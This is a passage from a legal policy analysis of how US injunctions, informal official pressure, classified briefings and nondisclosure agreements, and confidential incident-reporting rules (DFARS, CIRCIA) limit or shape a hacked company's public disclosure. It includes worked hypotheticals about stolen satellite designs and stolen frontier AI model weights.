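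A company's own knowledge is harder to separate from the government's when an FBI agent prompts the discovery. Suppose an agent calls a company and tells it to look at a particular server, where its engineers find logs of six months of intrusions. The company owned the logs but would not have read them without the call. It could plausibly claim their contents as its own knowledge and announce the intrusions without mentioning the call. The government could reply that the company knows about the intrusions only because an agent revealed an investigative secret. Because many victims learn of intrusions from outsiders, this gap in the law could matter often.

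Courts have largely upheld gags that stop companies from disclosing the government's own demands, as long as a company can get a judge to review the gag. The cases differ mainly over who has to start the review and how much the government has to prove.

- In *Doe v. Mukasey* (2008), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and two neighboring states, found fault with the rules for national security letters as Congress had then written them. It allowed the gags to continue if the FBI told recipients that they could object and went to court itself when they did. Congress put a similar procedure into law in 2015.
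- *In re National Security Letter* (2017, amended in 2022) came from the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. The court applied strict scrutiny, under which the government must have a compelling reason for a restriction and restrict no more speech than necessary. It upheld the revised gags.
- The Ninth Circuit's *Twitter, Inc. v. Merrick Garland, et al* (2023) concerned a report in which Twitter wanted to say how many national-security demands it had received in the second half of 2013. The judges read classified evidence that Twitter's lawyers could not see, and upheld the FBI's deletions.

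EFF, a digital-rights group, warned that the Twitter decision might encourage broader censorship of people the government draws into its investigations against their will. That could include a hacked company. If a court treated everything a victim discovered while working with the FBI as part of a confidential process, it could silence the victim about most of the intrusion. But the decision did not go that far. The FBI deleted figures about the government's own demands, which would have shown foreign spies which services the government was watching. A victim's account of a break-in may reveal nothing of that kind.

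### The case for an injunction, and the answer

An agency would have the best chance in court if it could show a specific danger and asked for only a short delay. Suppose the FBI finds a frontier model's stolen weights on a rented server in a friendly country, and the local police will seize the server on Thursday. The FBI tells the developer on Monday, and on Tuesday the developer replies that it will announce the theft the next morning. The thieves would read the announcement and move the file, and nobody could then recover it. The Justice Department asks a federal judge for a 48-hour restraining order.

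The harm would be immediate and irreversible, as Stewart's test requires, and Warren's ruling would support acting without a statute. The developer knows about the theft only because the FBI told it, so under Pan's reasoning its speech might deserve less protection. The order would also let the developer speak freely from Thursday.

The government could strengthen this case with a formula from *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), in which the Supreme Court weighed the gravity of a threatened evil "discounted by its improbability". For example, the police might have a 60% chance of recovering the only stolen copy if the developer stays quiet for two days, and a 5% chance if it speaks. If failing to recover the copy would cost $1 billion, an invented figure, the silence would be worth 55% of that, or $550 million. The court would have to weigh this benefit against a two-day delay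 in telling the public.

The developer's lawyers would first argue that no statute authorizes the injunction. In 1917 Congress refused to create a general power to stop publication, and it has since protected particular classes of secrets, such as codes and nuclear designs. The SEC's procedure for delaying disclosure also leaves the decision to the company. A judge who issued the injunction would create a power that neither Congress nor the SEC had chosen to create. Warren's remark that he did not need a statute is weak authority, because he had one and no higher court endorsed the remark.

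They would then dispute the prediction. In *Nebraska Press* the Supreme Court overturned a gag order on reporters because other measures could have protected the trial and it was far from clear that the order would work. Here the thieves might already know that the FBI had found their server. The developer's employees, its cloud company and its outside security firm might all know of the theft, and an order against the developer might not stop the others from leaking it. The developer could also offer to announce the theft without mentioning the server, but any announcement would alert the thieves, so that offer might not save the raid.

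The government would probably win its 48-hour delay in this example, but few real requests for silence come with a seizure date. Officials who want to protect an informant may want silence for as long as he is in danger, which could be years. They would have to persuade a judge that a general statement about an intrusion would surely expose him. With a longer delay and a less certain danger, the case would be more like the Pentagon Papers case, and the company would probably win.

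Officials can delay publication even if they eventually lose in court. A company normally has to obey an injunction while it appeals, and a judge can punish it for disobedience even if a higher court later finds the injunction unconstitutional. *The New York Times* stopped printing the Pentagon Papers for about two weeks, and *The Progressive* held back its article for about six months. A six-month delay would have outlasted the 33 days between the Justice Department's determination and F5's announcement. But a public lawsuit would alert the intruder. Officials would first have to learn what the company planned to publish, then ask the court to seal the case.

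None of the main AI measures of 2025 forbids a developer to announce that it has been hacked. On January 20 President Trump revoked a 2023 order that had required developers of the largest models to tell the government how they protected their weights. His order of January 23 called for a plan to promote American AI, and one in December directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. California's frontier AI law, signed in September, requires developers to report certain serious incidents to the state. An executive order could not easily impose such a ban, because the president cannot make private speech a crime without an act of Congress, though he can tell agencies what to put in their contracts.

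### Pressure without an order

Some contracts already restrict what a hacked company can say. Under a standard clause in defense contracts, DFARS 252.204-7000, a contractor may not release unclassified information about the contract or a related program without written approval from the government's contracting officer. If spies stole drawings of an aircraft part that a company makes for the Air Force, the company could disclose the break-in but might need approval to say which drawings were taken. The officer could withhold that approval without going to a judge or the Attorney General. A free-speech challenge is harder because the company accepted the restriction when it signed the contract.

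The government can also reward or punish a company in ways that no contract mentions. A telephone company needs licenses from the FCC, and an AI developer that wants advanced chips in a foreign data center may need an export license. A company that has just lost its customers' data may fear an investigation into its security and want officials to see it as a cooperative victim. It may also need their help, as Kaseya's customers did when they could not unlock their files until the FBI handed over the key. A company waiting for such a key would hesitate to refuse the bureau a favor.

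An official may never have to mention any of this, and outsiders can seldom prove that it affected a company's decision. Joseph Nacchio, who ran the telephone company Qwest, said in court papers released in 2007 that the NSA had denied Qwest a large contract after he refused to join a surveillance program he thought illegal. He made the claim while defending himself against insider trading charges, so he had an obvious reason to blame the government for Qwest's lost business. A jury convicted him, and no court established whether the NSA had retaliated.

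The First Amendment limits how officials can pressure a company to stay silent. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent a book distributor letters saying that certain books were unsuitable for young people and thanking it in advance for its cooperation. A police officer then visited to ask what it had done. The commission had no power to ban a book, but the Supreme Court held that its letters amounted to censorship. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the court unanimously confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company but may not threaten punishment to suppress speech.

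Judges in such cases consider the official's tone, whether the official has power over the company, whether the company took the message as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. An FBI agent who asks a company to wait because an announcement this week could get an informant killed is giving a reason. If a contracting officer makes the same request and adds that the company's contract is up for renewal in June, the request begins to look like a threat. Most real conversations are probably closer to the first example, though an executive may still worry about the renewal.

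A company that gives in to a threat could sue, but it would have to reveal the intrusion and fight an agency whose help or business it still wants. A customer who sued after learning of an intrusion months late would have to show that the company would have disclosed it sooner if nobody had asked it to wait. Social-media users faced a similar difficulty in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), where they claimed that federal officials had pressed platforms to remove their posts. The Supreme Court rejected the case because the users could not show that the officials, rather than the platforms' own policies, were responsible.

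## Classified briefings and what cleared company staff may not repeat

Anyone who receives classified information normally has to sign a promise to keep it secret first, and breaking that promise can lead to prison. Officials can therefore rely on it to keep a company's staff silent without going to a judge or making a threat. The promise covers what an agency reveals about an intrusion but not what the company finds in its own records, although someone who knows both may find it hard to discuss one without giving away the other.

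### How company staff come to hold secrets

A government agency has to sponsor a person for a security clearance, usually because the person's employer has a classified contract or runs something the agency wants to protect, such as a power grid. Investigators then check the person's finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. A clearance makes someone eligible to receive classified information, but they must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and need the particular information for their work.

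The security clearance process can take months and is generally open only to US citizens. *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a report on how the government could recruit AI experts in a crisis, lists both problems among the main barriers.

A company with classified contracts also needs a clearance of its own, and its senior manager must normally hold a personal one, so the chief executive of a defense contractor can receive at least some classified information. Other directors can often stay uncleared if they formally agree not to receive any. A software company that does no classified work may have one cleared employee or none.

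An agency that needs to warn someone without a clearance can arrange a read-in, which gives that person one-time access to a classified briefing. The person signs a nondisclosure agreement, hears the briefing in a secure room and leaves without notes. In 2018, federal agencies used one-day read-ins to brief state election officials, most of whom were still waiting for full clearances.

Some briefings take place through standing bodies such as the Enduring Security Framework, which brings technology and defense companies together with intelligence officials. The Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence agreed to sponsor it in October 2008, and its executives first met the following January, according to a CISA booklet (2024). The NSA also runs a Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which offers free security services to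 defense contractors, and an AI Security Center, which uses intelligence to look for weaknesses in AI systems. By September 2024 the collaboration center had enlisted more than 1,000 cybersecurity companies and was forming a smaller number of partnerships with AI companies, The Washington Times (2024) reported. Much of the center's work is unclassified, so a company can be a partner without any of its staff receiving classified information.

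### What the agreement requires

The standard agreement is a government form, the SF-312. The signer promises never to reveal classified information to anyone the government has not authorized to receive it, even if the information is spoken or appears in an unmarked document. The promise continues after the job and the clearance end, unless the government releases the signer in writing. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), agencies keep the signed forms for 50 years.

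The government explains the form to signers in its *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*. A secret remains classified even after a newspaper prints it, so a signer who confirms the report makes a second unauthorized disclosure. The form preserves the right to report wrongdoing to Congress and to inspectors general.

A signer who breaks the promise can lose the clearance and any job that requires it. The government can also ask a court to stop a disclosure, claim any money the signer earned from it, or prosecute. The Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for revealing defense information. 18 U.S.C. 798 sets the same maximum for knowingly revealing classified details of how the United States intercepts communications. That law applies even to people who never signed anything, so a chief executive who heard such details from a colleague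 could be prosecuted for repeating them.

People who receive "sensitive compartmented information", which comes from intelligence sources and methods such as intercepted messages, sign an agreement separate from the SF-312. It requires them to submit to the government anything that contains such information, or that they have reason to believe derives from it, before showing it to people without access. The agency then has up to 30 working days to respond. The SF-312 alone does not require signers to submit what they write.

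The leading case on these promises is the Supreme Court's *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the agency's work in South Vietnam without submitting it for the review he had agreed to when he joined. The government did not claim in the lawsuit that the book contained classified information, but the court held that he had breached a duty of trust and ordered him to hand over everything he earned from the book. It ruled without hearing oral argument, and the encyclopedia entry *Snepp v. United States 444 U.S. 507 (1980)* criticizes the court's "failure to meet head-on" the free-speech questions.

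Snepp had promised to submit anything he wrote about the CIA for review, a broader promise than most company staff make. But as his case shows, a court may enforce such a promise without asking whether the publication did any harm. A cleared employee who skips a required review therefore can't rely on the text being harmless as a defense.

### A briefing and a log about the same theft

Suppose a listed company makes satellite antennas, and only its security chief has a clearance. On Monday, May 3, 2027, an intelligence agency tells her that a particular foreign service has the company's designs from the past three years. The agency knows this because it can read one of that service's servers. On May 12, without having been told where to look, two uncleared engineers investigating a slow backup discover that a stranger used an administrator's account in April to copy 40 gigabytes of designs.

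| Statement | Where the knowledge came from | Who may make it publicly |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder copied 40 gigabytes of designs in April | The company's logs | The company |
| The intruder's tools match those of a particular foreign service | An outside security firm's analysis | The company or the firm, but the security chief may not confirm it |
| The foreign service has three years of designs | The briefing | Nobody at the company, unless the agency agrees |
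| The agency can read the service's server | The briefing | Nobody at the company, unless the agency agrees |
| An agency briefed the security chief | Her own experience | It depends on whether the meeting was itself classified, so she has to ask |

The company can publish its logs because the government has no authority to classify them. Executive Order 13526, which sets the rules for classification, covers only information that the government owns or controls, or that is produced by or for it. If the company gives the FBI a copy of the logs, the bureau may classify its own report on them, but the company's original logs remain unclassified. This would not hold if the logs came from a network that the company ran under a classified contract.

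Court rulings on former officials support the same conclusion. In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the CIA's deletions from a former officer's article, but said the government may not censor material that is unclassified or comes from public sources. The antenna company's claim is stronger in one respect, because the engineers never promised the government anything.

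Even so, a lawyer would probably advise the company to talk to the agency before publishing. The main difficulty is proving that the company made the discovery independently. If the security chief had told the engineers on May 4 to examine the backup server, which nobody had reason to suspect, that instruction might have revealed part of the secret. Agencies can prevent this by supplying a "tear line", an unclassified version of a warning that the recipient may pass on. It might contain only a recommendation that the company check its backup systems for logins since March.

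The security chief also has to be careful about what she says after the discovery. If the engineers blame a criminal gang, she can't tell them they are wrong. If they conclude that the intruder took only the April files, she can't mention the other designs. She can recommend whatever she would recommend after any serious break-in, such as hiring an outside firm to search every system, but an oddly specific recommendation would reveal that she knows more.

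A cleared employee's lawyer would worry more about her than about the company. She could lose her clearance through an administrative process, without a criminal trial, while the company would risk only annoying an agency. The safest course is for uncleared people to investigate and write the announcement, keeping dated records of how they learned each fact. If she has received compartmented information and edits the draft, she might have to submit it for review. A company that decided on May 17 that the theft was material would have to file by May 21, but a review that began on May 17 could last until June 30.

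### When the chief executive can't be told

During the nine days before the engineers found anything, the security chief knew that a foreign service had the company's designs, but she could not tell the chief executive, the board or the disclosure committee (the managers who decide what the company must tell investors). The committee did not know there was an incident to discuss, and it might never have found out if the engineers had not looked at the backups.

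The company must judge an incident's materiality without unreasonable delay after discovering it, so it matters whether the company "knew" of the theft during those nine days. Courts generally treat a company as knowing what its employees learn in the course of their work. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of the common law that judges often follow, makes an exception when the employee owes someone else a duty not to tell. By that reasoning, the company did not discover the theft until May 12. No court appears to have applied the exception to a Form 8-K.

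The problem continues once the committee has an incident to judge. Suppose the 40 gigabytes turn out to contain designs for an antenna that the company is about to discontinue. The committee could reasonably find the theft immaterial, but the security chief knows that the foreign service also has the plans for next year's main product. If the committee asks whether she agrees, she can't answer honestly, and refusing to answer would itself be a hint. Many companies also ask senior managers to confirm in writing, before each quarterly report, that they know of nothing important that the report leaves out, which she could not truthfully do.

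She can ask the agency to brief the chief executive and the company's top lawyer too, which is probably her best option in most cases. They could then order a wider investigation without explaining why. But they could not tell the rest of the board, and the chief executive personally certifies the company's quarterly reports. SEC rules let a company leave classified information out of a filing, but not publish a statement that its chief executive knows to be misleading, so some executives might reasonably prefer not to attend the briefing.

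As a result, if the people who judge materiality never learn the decisive fact, the company may not have to file a disclosure, and the Attorney General never has to approve a delay. This can happen without officials intending it, because an agency that briefs only the security chief may be following its usual rule of telling as few people as possible.

### Whether the briefings help

The government's best argument for classified briefings is that some warnings would not reach companies without them. In the spring of 2010, officials told computer-company executives at a secret session of the Enduring Security Framework, "We can turn your computer into a brick," NPR reported two years later. They were describing an attack that can leave a computer useless by wrecking its firmware, the built-in code that starts it. By June 2011, the framework's members had a plan to deal with the threat, according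 to CISA. A public warning in 2010 would have told attackers about the weakness before the manufacturers could fix it.

The executives could act on that briefing by ordering changes to their products without explaining where the idea came from. A warning about an intrusion is harder to act on, because dozens of engineers may have to search for the intruder, and they need to know what to look for.

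Critics say that agencies restrict information so tightly that the recipients can't act on it, or that it arrives too late to be useful. A 2011 Pentagon trial, in which the NSA supplied classified threat data to help protect defense contractors' networks, supports the second complaint. The *Washington Post* reported in January 2012 that, according to Carnegie Mellon University researchers, only two of the 52 incidents detected during the trial were identified using NSA data that the companies didn't already have. This suggests that the companies already knew most of what the agency was guarding, though the program may still have been worthwhile if those two incidents were serious.

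Russian hackers probed state election systems in 2016, but the Department of Homeland Security did not tell the chief election officials of all the targeted states until September 2017. Kirstjen Nielsen, then the department's secretary, told senators in March 2018 that only about 20 of roughly 150 eligible state officials had full clearances. Officials could be read in to classified information for a single meeting, but they still could not brief the technicians who ran the voter database.

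Agencies can avoid much of this by removing the sensitive details and publishing the rest. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI publicly warned that Chinese AI companies were copying the abilities of American models by training their own models on the American models' answers (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). Every developer could read the warning and share it with all of its engineers. Publication works less well when only one company is the target, because a detailed warning might reveal how the agency knew. Two months earlier, former officials had told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies were not keeping pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

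### Clearances and secrets at AI developers

Frontier developers now employ people whose work requires clearances, but there appears to be no public count of them. OpenAI's job advertisement *Personnel Security Specialist* describes a team that makes sure employees have the "clearances, accesses, briefings, and government approvals" they need for classified programs. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* reports that the full text of the agreements under which OpenAI and Google do classified work for the Pentagon is not public.

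The companies have also hired many former officials. OpenAI has recruited from the CIA, its head of corporate security spent almost 24 years at the FBI, and its board includes former NSA head Paul Nakasone. Anthropic's national security advisory council, set up in 2025, includes David Cohen, who was twice deputy director of the CIA. These details come from a Financial Times article summarized by Constantin (2026) in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*. Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work by mid-November 2026, compared with 14 in all of 2025, according to Ma (2026) in *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*.

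Former officials must keep protecting the secrets they learned in office, but they do not automatically keep access to new ones. If Nakasone has a current clearance, the NSA could warn him about a theft from OpenAI, and he might be unable to tell the other directors. The same problem could now affect investor filings by Anthropic, which listed its shares in November 2026.

Government Executive (2026) reported that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells agencies, including the FBI, to build "deep, proactive" relationships with AI companies. According to Just Security's *Vetting foreign AI talent*, the memorandum also calls for partnerships to secure the most advanced models, which could include help with vetting personnel. An engineer who only passes a background check does not have a clearance, has not signed an SF-312, and is not allowed to hear classified information.

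In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said that "a lot of conversations" were taking place with the companies that build frontier models, but he did not name the companies, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). In a December 8 statement quoted by Lotz (2026) in *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*, the agency said of AI labs that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting their models, research, and people" and that it was working with the labs to defend against them. In these statements, neither Kosiba nor the agency said who had received a classified briefing or whether any briefing concerned an actual intrusion.

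Secrecy can also keep a developer from learning what its own model can do. According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), a June 2026 executive order has the NSA measure models' hacking abilities with a classified test, and the agency may or may not tell the developer the result.

The clearest recent example of secrecy between the government and AI developers involves research rather than an intrusion. Researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI found flaws in some widely used internet encryption while testing their companies' unreleased models. The companies told the government, and the matter stayed secret for months, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The NSA asked both companies to pause the work and to confine any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency, according to a *New York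 Times* report relayed in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026).

On December 5 the companies announced the discoveries in a joint statement published by Anthropic (2026). They described "close consultation on what to disclose and when" with the government, and said they would not publish their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. The statement does not mention an order or a nondisclosure agreement. The companies owned their discoveries, as the antenna maker owned its logs, so they appear to have withheld these details partly because officials wanted them to and partly by their own choice.

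Reuters reported on December 6 that the NSA is considering rules that would require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at important findings. According to Constantin (2026), in *NSA AI cryptography curbs*, it is unclear whether these rules will become formal or how anyone would enforce them.

A clearance requirement would bind the researchers to the SF-312 nondisclosure agreement, but it would not make their discoveries classified. Under the present classification order, the government could classify the discoveries only if it owned or controlled them, or if the companies did the research on its behalf. The same limit would apply if a cleared engineer at one of these companies found in the company's own logs that someone had copied a model's weights.

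## Incident reports that only the government sees

A company that finds such a theft in its own logs may have to tell the government within three days, even if it never has to tell anyone else. The DFARS clause already requires these reports from defense contractors, and CIRCIA will require them from far more companies once its rule takes effect. The government has to keep the reports confidential, but the company can still publish what it knows.

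### What defense contractors must report

*Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024) is a clause in nearly all defense contracts except those solely for off-the-shelf commercial products. It protects "covered defense information", which is unclassified but restricted material such as engineering drawings, technical manuals and source code with a military or space use. Contractors must pass the clause on to subcontractors who handle this information.

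The threshold for reporting is much lower than the SEC's materiality test. A contractor must report any action taken through a computer network that compromises a system holding this information, or that has even a "potentially adverse effect" on the system or its contents. This applies even without evidence that anyone copied anything. The contractor must also report an incident that hampers work the government has designated as critical to moving or supplying the armed forces.

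The report is due within 72 hours of discovery. The contractor must also work out which computers, accounts and data the intruder reached, and send any malicious software it isolates to the department's Cyber Crime Center. For at least 90 days after reporting, the contractor must keep exact copies of the affected systems and its relevant records of network traffic, so that the department can ask for them. It must also let the department examine the equipment on request.

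Subcontractors report directly to the department and give the company that hired them only the report's serial number. A large aircraft maker may therefore learn that a supplier has had an incident but not what the intruder took.

The government must protect information that identifies the contractor or reveals its trade secrets, but it can share what it receives quite widely. The clause lets the department pass a contractor's data to law-enforcement and counterintelligence investigators, to organizations that can help stop the attack, and to other defense contractors in a voluntary threat-sharing program. The department can share the report itself more widely, with anyone who has a lawful government purpose, because the clause treats it as information created by or for the department. An FBI agent may therefore read the report a few days later and call the company to ask it to delay disclosure.

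A contractor might hesitate to report a break-in to its most important customer. The purchasing rules that accompany the clause, also titled *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, partly address this concern. Under these rules, a report is not by itself evidence of poor security, though the contracting officer can still consider the incident when assessing the contractor as a whole.

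These duties are likely to spread. In July 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War (2026), suspended the next phase of a program for certifying contractors' security but kept the clause as the baseline. Starks (2026) reports in *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data* that similar rules for contractors across the government, also with a 72-hour deadline, were close to completion in October.

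### Espionage reports from cleared companies

Under the eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, companies with security clearances must also promptly send the nearest FBI office a written report of any "actual, probable, or possible espionage" at any of their locations. They may phone first, but they must follow up in writing whatever the FBI decides to do, and send a copy of the written report to the agency that oversees their clearance.

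If a company suspects a loss of classified information, it must open an inquiry at once. If the inquiry confirms the loss, the company must report it promptly and send a fuller account when the inquiry ends, including the names of the people responsible. A defense contractor must immediately report any cyber incident on a classified system, with a description of the method, a sample of any malicious software it has isolated, and a summary of the military programs the intruder may have compromised.

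The espionage duty is the broadest of these because it isn't limited to classified systems. Suppose an AI developer with a clearance finds that a foreign intelligence service has probably copied a model's weights from the developer's ordinary commercial network. The DFARS clause may not apply, either because the weights have nothing to do with a defense contract or because the model is sold off the shelf. But the theft looks like "possible espionage" at one of the company's locations, so the company would probably have to tell the FBI in writing. A developer might avoid this duty by placing its classified work in a separate subsidiary that alone holds the clearance.

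### CIRCIA's deadlines and the unfinished rule

CIRCIA extends confidential reporting well beyond defense. Under Title 6 of the U.S. Code, a covered company must report a covered incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing that it has occurred. A company that pays a ransom must report the payment within 24 hours, even if the attack was too minor to report. The 72-hour duty matters more for espionage, which rarely involves a ransom demand.

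A company must describe the affected systems, the likely dates of the intrusion, the weaknesses the intruder used and the defenses that were in place. It must also give the types of data taken and any identifying details about the intruder, if it knows them. Until the incident is over, it must update the report when it learns something substantial.

None of this is compulsory yet. CISA published its proposed rule, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), on April 4, 2024, and the law gave it 18 months from then to issue a final rule. It missed that deadline in October 2025 and a later target of May 2026. A shutdown of its parent department disrupted its schedule, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA sent a final version to the White House for review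 on October 1, 2026.

The review was still pending on November 10, when Mascellino (2026) noted in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* that only civilian federal agencies were required to report to CISA. The rule had apparently not appeared by early December. Such reviews can take up to 90 days, in this case until December 30. The text under review is secret, and the law firm Wiley cautioned in a post, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, that it was unclear how far CISA had changed its proposal.

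The 2024 proposal would cover any company that is in one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy, health care and information technology, and is too large to count as a small business. It would also cover smaller companies that meet criteria specific to their sector. CISA estimated that the rule might reach 316,000 organizations by 2033, according to Jenner & Block's *CISA Announces Proposed Cyber Incident Reporting Rule*.

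An incident would be substantial enough to report if it had any one of four effects, as Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, describe them:

- a substantial loss of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system
- a serious effect on safety and resilience
- a significant disruption of operations
- a significant compromise through a third party, such as a cloud company

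At CISA's public meetings in June 2026, many speakers wanted the agency to drop the size test, and several warned that the broad definition of an incident would overwhelm it with trivial reports. CISA asked them for alternative wording but promised no changes.

To see how the duties fit together, suppose the final rule matches the proposal and is in force in May 2027. The satellite-antenna company from the earlier example has defense contracts and a clearance. On Wednesday, May 12, its engineers find that an intruder has copied 40 gigabytes of designs.

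| Deadline | Who learns of the theft | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Promptly | The FBI | Industrial security rules |
| Saturday, May 15 | The Defense Department | DFARS clause |
| Saturday, May 15 | CISA | CIRCIA |
| Sunday, May 16 | Other agencies that receive CISA's reports | CIRCIA, within 24 hours of CISA receiving the report |
| Friday, May 21 | Investors, if the company decides on May 17 that the theft is material | Item 1.05 |

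At least three agencies would know about the theft before the company had to tell investors. The company would have to report to agencies even if it found the theft immaterial.

CIRCIA could eventually excuse the company from reporting twice if another agency already receives substantially similar information on a similar schedule and has agreed to share it with CISA. The 2024 proposal did not identify any existing reports that would qualify. But in September 2026, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

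### Whether stolen weights would be reportable

AI is not one of the 16 sectors. A frontier developer fits best in information technology, because it sells software services to other businesses. The large developers would easily exceed the small-business limit, which is about $47 million in yearly revenue for a software publisher. The proposal would also cover companies of any size that knowingly supply information technology to the federal government. It would therefore probably cover large developers, as well as Amazon, Google and Microsoft as cloud providers.

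The size test measures revenue or staff, not a model's abilities, so it could miss a well-funded laboratory that has trained a powerful model but sold very little. If CISA drops the size test, as many speakers wanted, the rule might also miss a large developer with no federal customers. CISA could prevent both outcomes by naming frontier developers in the rule. The statute requires it to consider how compromising a company would affect national security and how likely a foreign country is to target that company, and both factors support covering frontier developers.

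The theft itself should qualify as a reportable incident. Morrison Foerster's *CISA’s Very Broad Proposed Rule for “Critical Infrastructure” Entities* notes that the proposal covers incidents that cause a substantial loss of confidentiality, so a theft can qualify even if it doesn't damage or interrupt anything. Fein and colleagues add that the affected data need not be critical infrastructure. A developer would have difficulty arguing that the loss of its most valuable file was not substantial.

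Whether the cloud provider must report as well depends on how the thief got in.

| How a foreign government gets the model | Must the developer report? | Must the cloud provider report? |
|---|---|---|
| It steals an engineer's password and copies the weights from rented storage | Probably | Probably not, if the provider's own systems were sound |
| It breaks into the provider's administrative systems and copies the weights from there | Probably, once the developer knows | Probably |
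| It bribes one of the developer's engineers to copy the weights | Probably, if the final rule treats this as unauthorized access | Probably not |
| It trains its own model on answers from the developer's public service | Probably not, because nobody broke into a system | Probably not |

If a spy breaks into a developer's cloud provider, CISA could hear of the theft before the developer does. CIRCIA requires the provider to report to CISA but doesn't require it to warn its customer. The developer can make that warning a term of its contract, and Fein and colleagues advise companies to require prompt notice from their suppliers.

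The 72 hours begin only when the company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. An engineer might find that an intruder reached the server holding the weights but have no logs showing whether he copied them. The company could then argue that it needed more time to establish a substantial loss. CISA says a company with this kind of problem can report what it knows and add the rest later.

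### What the government does to a company that doesn't report

CIRCIA sets no fine for missing the deadline. If CISA has reason to believe that a company has not reported an incident, it first asks the company for information. If it gets no adequate answer within 72 hours, its director can issue a subpoena, and the Justice Department can ask a court to enforce it. A company that still refuses can be held in contempt of court. In *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for Sweeping New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026), a security executive says that federal contractors also risk losing the right to bid for government work.

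A company keeps the law's protections if it reports late but voluntarily, or answers CISA's first request. If it waits for a subpoena, it loses an important one, because CISA can then give what it learns to prosecutors and regulators, who may use it against the company.

This procedure depends on CISA suspecting an incident. After a quiet theft of a model's weights, CISA might have no reason to ask unless an intelligence agency or an employee tipped it off. The duty would work better on developers that want to obey the law than on one that thought nobody would find out.

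### Who has to keep the report secret

CIRCIA exempts a company's incident report from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act and similar state laws. Filing the report does not waive the company's trade-secret protection or its legal privileges, such as the confidentiality of its lawyers' advice. Nobody can sue the company merely for filing, and neither the report nor drafts written solely to prepare it can be used as evidence in court.

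These protections cover the report but not the underlying facts. Shareholders suing a hacked company could not demand the form it sent to CISA, but they could still demand its logs, its engineers' emails and any investigation it commissioned for another purpose.

Regulators also may not use information obtained solely through such a report to take action against the company, unless they accept CISA reports as a way to meet their own reporting rules. In this respect, confidentiality weakens the enforcement of public disclosure. If CISA passed the SEC a report revealing a material theft that the company had hidden from investors, the SEC could not base a case on that report unless the exception applied. It would have to learn of the theft another way, for example from a whistleblower.

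But none of these provisions tells the company to be silent, as their wording makes clear.

| Provision | Who must keep the secret | What they must protect |
|---|---|---|
| DFARS clause | "The Government" | Information that identifies the contractor or reveals its trade secrets |
| CIRCIA, on records requests | Agencies that hold the report | The report |
| CIRCIA, on warnings to companies and the public | "The Agency", meaning CISA | The identity of the victim |
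| A 2002 law on infrastructure information that companies volunteer | Federal officers and employees | The information and its source |

Under the 2002 law, a federal employee who willfully reveals protected information can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 6, Domestic Security*. The law sets no such penalty for the company that supplied the information. A company could report an intrusion to CISA and describe it in a press release the next day without breaking any of these laws.

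The DFARS clause also states that it "in no way abrogates" a contractor's other duties to report, and CIRCIA contains no exemption from SEC filings. A company therefore can't use its confidential report as a legal excuse for missing an Item 1.05 filing. Contract clauses and employees' secrecy agreements may still limit what it can publish.

### Whether private reports replace public ones

A confidential report can still make public disclosure less likely. A company that has told CISA can truthfully say it has "notified the authorities", which may satisfy a customer who doesn't ask for details. Its executives may feel they have done their duty. The report also gives officials an early chance to ask the company to keep quiet. In the antenna example, they would have nearly a week before the filing to investors, and much longer if the company took a month to decide whether the theft was material.

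The usual argument for confidential reporting is that victims tell the government more when they can do so privately. Publicity harms the victim, while most of the benefit of the warning goes to other companies. Confidentiality prevents much of that harm, and CISA can still use the reports to warn others without naming the victim.

Both arguments can be right, as an invented example of 100 hacked companies shows.

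| Reporting system | Companies that tell the government | Companies that tell the public |
|---|---|---|
| No confidential reports | 20 | 20 |
| Confidential reports, with no effect on public disclosure | 60 | 20 |
| Confidential reports that replace some public disclosures | 60 | 12 |

In the last row, the government learns of 40 more intrusions and the public learns of eight fewer. That may be a good trade if the intrusions resemble one another, because officials can use the 60 reports to give everyone better warnings. It is a worse trade if the eight include the theft of a frontier model, which people might want to know about even if no warning could help them.

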